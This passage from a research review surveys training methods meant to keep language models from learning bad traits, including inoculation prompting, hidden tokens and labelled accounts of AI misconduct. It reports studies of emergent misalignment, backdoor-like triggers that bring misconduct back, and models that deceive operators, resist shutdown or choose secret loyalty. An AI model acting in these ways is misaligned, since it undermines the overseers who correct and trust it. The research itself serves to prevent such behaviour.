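The prompt's meaning still matters in some experiments. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt closely resembling a working one, but without the mention of flawed code, didn't prevent misalignment in GPT-4.1. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much worse than relevant ones. Riché and Warncke used weaker models and a single training run for each data point, and accept that real inoculation accounts for most of the effect when the method succeeds. With the Reddit replies, irrelevant prompts reduced toxicity, but requests for toxicity reduced it more on average. A fair estimate of inoculation's effect would compare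 it with an irrelevant prompt rather than with no prompt.

The objection should apply less to conditional pretraining, because good text is also labelled in training and the developer supplies the same label when the model is in use. An inoculated model is never trained without the prompt, which is how people will use it, so its behaviour then depends on how its training generalises to the prompt's absence.

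### Showing the model where the label stops applying

One fix is to add that missing training. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, call their version stratified inoculation prompting. A classifier picks out examples that are almost certainly clean, and these get ordinary prompts, unrelated sentences or instructions *not* to show the bad trait. Every other example gets the inoculation prompt. The clean examples can be as few as 5 percent of the data if the developer repeats them until they make up a quarter of the training.

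Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this on five pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, with three training runs for each. They measured leakage, which is how often the unwanted trait appeared after prompts that didn't ask for it. Leakage fell to the level of models trained only on clean examples, and the models kept more of the wanted trait than models trained with ordinary inoculation did. Giving all the clean examples the same neutral prompt restored the wanted trait but reduced leakage less than varied prompts did.

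They also put some examples in the wrong group on purpose. Inoculating clean examples did almost no harm. Giving ordinary prompts to bad examples steadily increased leakage, even though these mistakes affected only a third as much of the training at the same error rate. It is therefore safer for developers to label doubtful text as bad. In the earlier example of 100,000 sentences, 66 percent of those labelled bad at a low threshold were innocent. That would be a serious problem if training penalised the labelled sentences, but perhaps not if it inoculated them.

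A classifier's uncertain cases may be mostly one kind of text, such as African American English. Putting most harmless examples of the dialect under the inoculation prompt could then tie the dialect to that prompt, just as a fixed request for playfulness suppressed French. The tests with wrongly grouped examples did not include errors concentrated in one dialect.

Stratified inoculation deliberately leaves the exact training prompt as a trigger. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this trigger by also placing the prompt before some clean answers, so that it no longer reliably preceded bad ones. They also tried adding to the prompt a password that the company running the model can block.

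*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the inoculation prompt with a small set of extra parameters. The researchers first train these parameters to produce the bad trait, then attach them unchanged while the model learns its real task, and finally remove them. This left fewer and weaker surprise triggers than inoculation prompting. It also worked for hate speech, where prompting had failed because a model trained to refuse such requests didn't obey the inoculation prompt. The simplest version strongly suppressed bad traits but also lost more of the wanted ones, while the versions that kept more wanted traits left more triggers.

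### A label that users cannot type

Anyone can type an English label into a prompt, so *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) replaces the label with a new token that exists only during training.

1. They add the token to the vocabulary and give it a meaning, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad trait. The model has to say, for example, which of two answers contains more of whatever the token stands for. Only the numbers that represent the token change.
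2. They fine-tune the model with the token as the whole system prompt before each bad example. Clean examples with other prompts make up half of the training, as in stratified inoculation.
3. They remove the token from the model before anyone uses it.

The main tests used three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. After training on reckless extreme-sports advice marked with an English label, Qwen gave misaligned answers 32 percent of the time when someone typed the label. With the removed token instead of an English label, the rate was 0.1 percent. Across the main tasks where the comparison was informative, the rates were 12 to 32 percent with English labels and at most 8 percent with the token.

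Africa and Holmes also tried 21 typed prompts, including translations, descriptions of the trait and strings that looked like the token. For sports and finance, none made the advice noticeably more dangerous than the original model's. The first step seems necessary for this, because when they skipped it and left the token with the meaning of the word "thing", typing a look-alike brought the behaviour back.

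Africa and Holmes had more success when they used the model's parameters to search automatically for prompts. They recovered nearly as much of the trait from Gemma as with an English label and about half as much from OLMo, but failed with Qwen. The successful prompts were highly irregular or asked openly for bad advice, so a filter on users' input might catch them, but people who can download the model can run it without the filter. OLMo also lost part of the behaviour it was supposed to keep.

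The method failed on sycophancy and harassment. The table shows average harassment scores, multiplied by 100, for replies to the English request for harassment.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | No inoculation | English label and clean examples | Removed token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 60.2 | 25.4 | 50.0 |
| Gemma | 13 | 59.2 | 24.8 | 54.2 |
| OLMo | 65 | 81.8 | 26.4 | 40.6 |

Qwen and OLMo already wrote harassing replies on request, so marking the new examples with a token would not be enough to stop them. Gemma's result is harder to explain this way, because Gemma had mostly avoided harassment before the training and the token barely protected it. This suggests caution about using the method for toxicity, although the Reddit task was difficult. With every method, fine-tuning made the model much less persuasive, even though persuasion was the skill it was supposed to learn.

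Africa and Holmes conclude from tests of the models' internal activity that the token hides the bad behaviour without deleting it. The same may be true of the special token that Lee and colleagues never supply to users, and of the quarantine token in later work on pretraining data.

A method called GRAFT instead tries to delete the behaviour. It sends what the model learns from flagged examples into separate parameters, then removes those parameters. In the harassment test, it scored 4.4 for Qwen and 4.8 for OLMo, but its Gemma run failed a quality check. On extreme sports, it kept less of the wanted behaviour than the hidden token did for Qwen and Gemma. Developers may therefore have to choose between hiding a behaviour and deleting it along with some useful ones.

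### What later training does to the tie

A model trained on labelled text has already learned to write bad text, so further training only has to make it more likely to do so when no label is present. A model trained on filtered text would also have to learn how to write bad text. Toxicity would therefore probably return faster in the labelled model than in the filtered one.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately misgrouped some examples, and their results offer some indirect support. As more bad examples appeared under ordinary prompts, the bad trait became more common by default. But these examples were part of the same training run, and a later run might have a different effect. Too much training can also weaken inoculation, even when no examples are misgrouped. In preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues, the method seemed less effective after more training steps on the Reddit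 and coding data. They suspect that training gradually replaces the model's original understanding of the prompt.

Later training on harmless data can remove nearly all of the misbehaviour, even in the format that triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues took models that had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, and 0.41 percent of its answers in the Python format were misaligned. They stress that the second rate is ten times the first, but it amounts to only about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs).

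Dubiński and colleagues cite two less reassuring cases. In the first, Anthropic models that had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning received safety training on conversations. Their misalignment disappeared from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. In the second, models with deliberately planted triggers kept their hidden behaviour through several kinds of safety training. Later training seems to change behaviour mainly in contexts that resemble the training, so whether it repairs or damages a particular tie depends on what it contains.

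The timing of measures that begin in pretraining could also matter. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* compares four models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. Three were trained with the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags of *Safety Pretraining*, introduced at the start, after 20 percent of the tokens or after 60 percent. Until then, they trained only on safe text. The fourth trained on safe text throughout. All four were then trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and finally to solve school maths problems, as in *Safety Pretraining*.

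With ordinary generation, the models refused most reliably after the maths training if the measures had begun about 20 percent of the way through pretraining, though starting at the very beginning also worked well. With the search procedure that avoids the warning tag, starting at the very beginning worked best, as it had for the base models. Simple probes also separated safe from unsafe text best in the model trained with tags throughout.

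The researchers also attacked each model with extra prompt text optimised to overcome its refusals. With ordinary generation, the starting point made no noticeable difference. With the tag-avoiding search, models that started at 20 or 60 percent resisted much better than the other two. The best starting point for resisting an attack therefore differed from the best one for withstanding harmless fine-tuning.

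Early measures did not make the models less capable.

| Start of the safety measures | Tokens left for them | Average on seven ability tests | Trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| After 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| After 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never, safe text only | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The table also shows that models that started earlier saw more of the safety data, which weakens the comparison. The researchers reply that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. That is reasonable, but with only four starting points, it is hard to tell whether starting at 20 percent is really best or only looked best by chance.

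The researchers also combined the tags with rewritten pages and refusals. They trained a second set of models without tags, but none with tags alone, so the study can't show how long avoidance learned only from a label lasts. Researchers could test this directly for toxicity by pretraining three models, one on labelled text, one on filtered text and one on unmarked text. They would fine-tune each on harmless examples, then on a growing number of toxic ones, and measure toxicity with and without the good label. If the labelled model turned toxic after far fewer examples than the filtered one, labels would offer little protection in a model that anyone can download and fine-tune.

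## Labelled accounts of AI misbehaviour in training data

Training data contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive people, seek power or resist shutdown. Some are fiction, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew. Others are news reports or safety research. A model trained on these accounts may learn that AIs tend to behave this way, and may apply this to itself when developers later tell it that it is an AI. Labelling the accounts might let the model learn about such behaviour without taking it as a description of itself.

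### The argument for labels

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, the researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), argues that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about powerful models' bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt such goals. Turner wants researchers to measure the effect in existing models first, then compare remedies at a small scale, and then have an AI company try the best ones at full scale.

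One possible remedy is conditional training, in which a developer would put a control token in front of each account of AI misconduct and never supply that token when running the model. Daniel Tan, commenting on TurnTrout's post, suggested fine-tuning a small model on pessimistic writing about AI and then testing whether conditional pretraining helps. TurnTrout was more interested in scattering such writing through pretraining data to see whether the effect stays strong. Another commenter, Knight Lee, proposed inserting remarks into the dangerous text in which a "good AI" hopes that the events don't happen and names a better action. Lee admitted that this sounded far-fetched, but Minder and colleagues later tested something quite similar.

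The main reason to prefer labels to filtering is that developers may need models that know about misconduct. A commenter called Raemon wanted to use slightly superhuman AIs to help align much stronger ones, and doubted that AIs ignorant of how alignment fails could do this. Raemon also expected a very capable model to rediscover deception. TurnTrout replied that text saying "AI deceives" might make deception more likely, and that the aim is to prevent this, not to keep deception secret, just as training a model more on maths than on code doesn't hide code from it. That reply fits labels even better than filtering, because labels leave the text in the training data.

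One early observation suggests that models can apply such accounts to themselves. A commenter quoted Anthropic's report on Claude 4, which describes an early version of the model that sometimes mentioned "Jones Foods", a fictional chicken company from Anthropic's own experiments on misaligned AI. In those stories, the company was involved in training the model. The model had apparently absorbed published accounts of the experiments as facts about itself. A label should prevent this kind of confusion, although mentioning a fictional company is far from bad behaviour.

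In the discussion, a commenter called aggliu also worried that giving the well-behaved AI a special token could backfire, because a hostile prompt might then elicit the exact opposite of that AI, with all the bad behaviours at once. TurnTrout asked for evidence, and aggliu pointed to emergent misalignment.

Bronson Schoen's objection is about where the behaviour comes from. TurnTrout's post had cited a study that used influence functions to find the training text behind a model's statement that it would rather stay switched on. The post quoted one such text, a script about HAL 9000. Schoen noted that the next most influential text was about an exhausted man facing a snake. A model can evidently learn about self-preservation from stories about people, which nobody would label as accounts of AI misconduct.

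### How this differs from toxicity

An insult is bad text wherever it appears, and it is usually recognisable from its words. Accounts of AI misconduct, however, can be polite. A toxicity classifier would probably not flag the sentence "The system copied itself to another server and told its operators that it had not." The sentence could come from a thriller, or from a safety report that condemns the behaviour and recommends ways to prevent it. The report is useful and well written, but it still describes an AI that deceives its operators. A classifier meant to label such accounts therefore has to judge what a text implies about AIs.

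The good label is also harder to use for AI misconduct than for insults. A developer who wants no insults can ask for text labelled as free of them. But a useful assistant should be able to explain the plot of *2001* or help a researcher study deception, while behaving honestly itself. If a label means only "this text describes AI misconduct", leaving it out might make the model avoid the subject without making it behave any better. For the label to have the intended effect, the model has to learn from it that the AIs in these accounts are different from the assistant it will later play.

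To see what a label could achieve in the best case, suppose the training data contains 100 accounts of an AI facing shutdown. The AI resists in 60 and complies in 40. Suppose also that the model predicts its own behaviour from all the accounts that seem to apply to it.

| Treatment | Accounts of resisting that seem to apply | Accounts of complying | Predicted chance of resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
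| No label | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| All bad accounts deleted or labelled | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| Half of the bad accounts deleted or labelled | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| No label, 900 good accounts added | 60 | 940 | 6% |

As with toxicity, perfect labels do no better than perfect deletion in this example. When the classifier misses half of the bad accounts, labelling and deletion both help much less than adding good accounts. The example assumes that the model completely ignores labelled accounts when predicting its own behaviour. An experiment would have to show that this is true.

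### What unlabelled stories do

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the main experiment on how accounts of AI behaviour affect a model. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models differed in the text about AI in their training data.

The filtered model's pretraining data excluded documents that lists of words and phrases had flagged as being about AI or as hostile portrayals of other intelligent machines. The lists flagged 9.3 percent of the data, so the filter removed far more than accounts of misconduct. Other models were trained on all the web text plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1 percent of the total. There were two sets of invented documents, one in which the AI chose a harmful action and one in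 which it chose a good one. Both sets explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one example, the AI is designing its successor and can make the new model either share the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each of 2,671 questions based on articles about AI safety. They also tested the models on 1,503 questions based on textbooks, for which they wrote no documents. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action, before and after post-training.

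| Training data | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, main questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad stories added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad stories added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
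| Bad stories added after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good stories added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Good stories added after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |
| Filtered, good stories added throughout | 4% | 4% | 16% | 13% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the 45 percent for the ordinary base model is hard to interpret. If a model guesses on a share *g* of the questions and picks the misaligned action at a rate *r* on the rest, its score is

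$$\text{score} = \frac{g}{2} + (1-g)\,r$$

If *r* is 20 percent, a model scores 30 percent by guessing on a third of the questions and 45 percent by guessing on five sixths. The filtered model might therefore behave better than the ordinary one, or it might just guess less. The rise from 45 to 51 percent with bad stories throughout is equally ambiguous, and it disappeared on the held-out questions.

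The models that were given bad stories late in training provide much clearer evidence. They scored 67 to 74 percent, which guessing can't explain, and they also did badly on held-out questions. Unlabelled accounts of misconduct can therefore make a base model choose misconduct, at least when the accounts come near the end of training and deal with similar situations.

Good stories had a larger effect than filtering, as in the counting example. After post-training, filtering made no consistent difference to models that were also trained on good stories. This weakens the practical case for both filters and labels, since a developer may be able to leave the bad accounts in the data and outnumber them with good stories. However, models trained on good stories and unfiltered web text lost a little general ability, with average scores on seven tests falling by 2 to 4 percentage points.

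The held-out questions were new, but they covered much the same subjects, and the same language model had written both sets. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between the documents and the test may be the main reason the good stories worked so well. The stories barely changed the models' general personality scores and didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment.

### Why bad stories sometimes led to a better model

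After post-training, the model with bad stories throughout picked the misaligned action 27 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the ordinary model. It also did better than the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove later, as Li and colleagues found when they added 4chan posts to pretraining.

But exposure can't be the whole explanation, because the models that got bad stories only late saw about a tenth as many and still ended up worse than the ordinary one. Perhaps a model needs time to learn to tell bad conduct from good, and stories near the end mainly affect its predictions of its own behaviour. Tice and colleagues also saw the misalignment score of the model given bad stories throughout drop sharply early in midtraining, although the share of bad stories stayed the same, and they have no explanation for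 this.

Each condition had only one trained model, so the 8-point advantage could also be partly luck. The reported error margins cover variation between question wordings, but not between training runs.

The bad stories in these models' training data had no labels. The result gives some reason to think that training on stories about misconduct can benefit a model even without labels, if the stories come early in training and suitable post-training follows. It doesn't show whether labels would have increased the benefit or prevented the harm from stories that came late in training.

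Tice and colleagues did use a special token for a related purpose, as the name of a good character. They wrote 28,872 stories in which the character follows a list of good principles, and trained a model on them during midtraining. When told that it was this character, the model picked the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did, but far more often than models trained on the good documents described above. They also filtered this model's web text, which by itself makes misaligned choices less frequent, so the stories may have contributed little.

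They suggest that long stories are mostly plot and scenery, and that small models may not be able to apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes choices. Fiction about a helpful AI companion, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, also did much worse than the good documents. The stories may therefore have taught the models too little for the token to make a difference. A fairer test, which Tice and colleagues also recommend, would use the token in documents as direct as the others.

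### Tying misconduct to a quarantine token

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a model on accounts of AI misconduct, all labelled with a new token. The token names a "quarantine" mode in which AIs may misbehave so that researchers can study them. The method has three steps.

1. During midtraining, the model reads about 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well elsewhere. In one, a user reports jaw pain and a heavy left arm, and the AI recommends rest and ibuprofen. A researcher's note explains that the AI would normally have urged the user to get emergency care.
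2. After some ordinary chat training, the model is fine-tuned on dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt placing it in quarantine mode.
3. The researchers test it without the token.

Because of the second step, this tests inoculation as well as labelled accounts. The documents are meant to prepare the model to confine what it learns from the bad advice to quarantine mode. In some versions the advice was also in German, in capitals or in verse, to test whether the model would keep that harmless style but stop giving dangerous advice.

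In a 120-billion-parameter model, the documents reduced misalignment on the trained topics from 49 to 21 percent, compared with a model that had the same prompts during fine-tuning but no special documents. The average on six other tests, including offers to help the model escape its developers' control, fell from 41 to 17 percent. The harmless styles still carried over, though capitals and verse did so less often than with inoculation prompting.

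Inoculation prompting did better on the trained topics and about equally well on the other tests. The labelled documents did better in one set of reinforcement learning experiments that rewarded the model for dangerous advice. A mixture of documents about bad advice, rogue AIs and malicious users kept misalignment outside quarantine mode close to zero in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. When the model was also rewarded for following precise formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again did better.

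### What the quarantine documents taught

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote versions of the documents with harmless content. In some, the AI talks about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge whenever it is in quarantine mode. In others, the mode changes nothing. These documents still reduced misalignment, by an average of 9 percentage points on the trained topics and 13 on the other tests. Part of the benefit therefore comes from having a separate mode, even one that isn't linked to misconduct. In the reinforcement learning experiments, however, harmless content didn't reliably confine the misconduct.

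Training worked best with 300 million tokens of these documents, while 10 million had little effect. With 1.8 billion, misalignment on the trained topics was 38 percent, compared with 26 percent for the 300-million-token model in the same series. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the worse result may come from "negation neglect", in which models learn a statement but miss the words that deny or limit it. A model that often reads "in quarantine mode, the AI lies" may mainly learn that the AI lies. If so, labelling many accounts of misconduct could do more harm than labelling a few.

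The method's results also varied between models. It was not consistently effective at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion, it reduced misalignment on the other tests but made little difference on the trained topics, and documents about safe behaviour worked about as well as those about misconduct. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned the method only for the 120-billion-parameter model, so better settings might help the others, but a developer would have to find them for each new model.

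Mentioning a mode in ordinary words in the system prompt, without the special token, could bring the misconduct back. The next table shows misalignment in the 120-billion-parameter model under such prompts.

| System prompt | Trained topics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
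| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The word "quarantine" eliminated the benefit on the trained topics, and a developer can block the token but not every related word. In the reinforcement learning experiments, even prompts that denied being in quarantine mode often brought the misconduct back. Inoculation prompting showed the same weakness in earlier tests, so giving the label a new token and its own documents didn't solve it.

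However, the same four prompts had almost no effect before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice. Misalignment was zero on the trained topics and 2 percent on the other tests, whichever prompt the researchers used. Training on hundreds of millions of tokens of labelled misconduct did not by itself make the model misbehave on these tests. This is encouraging for labels, but the ordinary chat training may have been enough to prevent misbehaviour. Without a model trained on the same accounts unlabelled, we cannot tell how much the labels contributed.

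### Adding the assistant's own comments

In a method they call Synthetic Persona Pretraining, Minder and colleagues interrupted harmful documents with comments in the voice of the future assistant, instead of labelling the documents. A language model read the start of each document together with a "constitution" of 35 principles, then wrote a first-person reflection on the text. The reflections averaged 53 tokens, and each came at a random point in its document, after a special token that marked the change of speaker.

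About 10 percent of the documents got a reflection. Half of the text in these documents was harmless, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only next to harmful text. Post-training then used example answers in the same voice to connect the assistant with the character from pretraining.

Unlike a control token, a reflection doesn't change how the model predicts the bad text, because it comes partway through the document and the researchers prevented the model from using it when predicting the rest. The model learns the bad text as it would without the reflection, and separately learns how the assistant would respond to it.

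Minder and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with filtering. Their filter kept harmful documents in the data stream but gave them no weight in the loss. This had the same effect as deleting them, because each harmful document had its own training window.

The smaller models had 1.7 billion parameters. On a test with four possible actions per question, only one of which followed the constitution, the model with reflections throughout was right 37 percent of the time. The filtered model scored 30 percent and the ordinary one 26 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. On the moral dilemmas described earlier, all the small models did about equally badly.

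The differences were larger at 3 billion parameters. The model with reflections throughout followed the constitution 67 percent of the time, against 55 percent for the ordinary model, and chose the risky action in the dilemmas 18 percentage points less often. The filtered model showed no such improvement in the dilemmas. Models with reflections were also better than the filtered and ordinary models at resisting prompts meant to get around their refusals, and they did not refuse harmless requests noticeably more often.

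However, the ordinary model did best in dilemmas about whether an AI should resist correction by humans. Some of these categories contained few questions, but the result matters because developers would particularly want to prevent this kind of misconduct.

### Whether the comments or the example helped

Reflections both mark harmful text as harmful and demonstrate how a good assistant thinks. The results of Tice and colleagues suggest that demonstrations alone can have a large effect, so their advantage over filtering may not come from the marking.

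Smaller experiments with the 1.7-billion-parameter model support this. When the reflections were in the third person, which made them read more like a label or a critic's note, the model followed the constitution only about as well as the ordinary model did. Short summaries in place of reflections did no better. Reflections on harmful documents alone worked worse than reflections on both kinds. The assistant's own voice therefore seems to matter, although all the scores were close to chance and each version had only one training run.

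However, Minder and colleagues also trained a version to predict the reflections but not the harmful documents around them (loss masking, as described earlier). This version, too, followed the constitution only about as well as the ordinary model. If the reflections were useful only as examples of good conduct, masking the harmful text should have made little difference. Learning to predict that text may have helped the model understand what the reflections were about, but the experiment needs repeating in larger models.

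Post-training also accounted for much of the improvement. Just before post-training, the 3-billion-parameter model with reflections scored 52 percent on the constitution test, compared with 49 percent for the ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance. These scores aren't comparable with those after post-training, because the questions had a different format, but the gap between the models was much smaller than it was afterwards. When Minder and colleagues used the original answers from their post-training datasets instead of answers in the assistant's new voice, the models with reflections lost most of their advantage on the dilemmas.

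However, pretraining did give post-training something to build on. In one test, every post-training example that cited certain principles of the constitution was removed. The model with reflections still cited those principles 21 percent as often as it did after full post-training, while the ordinary model never cited them. A label of only "good" or "bad" contains no such principles for a model to learn.

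The harmful documents were also mostly ordinary web pages about people. Training on them shows that a model can learn values from comments on bad text in general, but it doesn't test whether comments or labels stop the model from treating stories about AIs as stories about itself.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare models that differ only in how they are trained on the same accounts of AI misconduct. Tice and colleagues have released their invented documents and models, so much of the material already exists. Their filtered model would be a good starting point because its training data contained little else about AI. Four versions of the model would be enough for a first test.

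| Version | Accounts of misconduct | What precedes each account |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | None, with ordinary text in their place | Nothing |
| Unlabelled | Included | Nothing |
| Labelled | Included | A control token |
| Explained | Included | The same token, which other documents explain |

The last version tests whether a bare token is enough. The other documents would explain that the token marks AIs whose behaviour the assistant does not share. Those documents should not demonstrate good conduct, because the experiment would otherwise have the same problem as the reflections.

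All four models would then get the same post-training. The researchers would measure how often each model picks the misaligned action when the prompt doesn't contain the token, using situations unlike those in the accounts. They would also have to check that the labelled models know what happened in the accounts and can discuss it, because otherwise a model that had ignored the labelled text would look like a success. Finally, they would prompt the models with the token, and with words that resemble it, to see how easily the misconduct comes back.

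Comparing the labelled model with the unlabelled one would show whether a label prevents harm. In Tice and colleagues' base models, adding bad stories late in training raised misaligned choices on the held-out questions from 40 to 68 percent, so there should be substantial harm to prevent. Comparing the labelled model with the one never trained on the accounts is a harder test. If the labelled model only matched it, the label would let a developer keep useful knowledge without making the model behave worse. If the labelled model did better, it would have learned something about good conduct from the accounts.

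A small version would be fairly cheap. Tice and colleagues put the full cost of training one of their models at about $35,000, but adding documents after midtraining took only a billion tokens, compared with 550 billion for the full run. Researchers could therefore afford to repeat each version several times.

If adding labels late in training showed no benefit, researchers would still need to try them from the start of pretraining, because labels might work only when added early, as Korbak and colleagues found with toxicity and personal data. Researchers would also need a harder test than two-choice questions to find out whether labels help a model that has already read good stories, because good stories added after midtraining had already cut the base model's misaligned choices to 1 percent, leaving almost no room for improvement.
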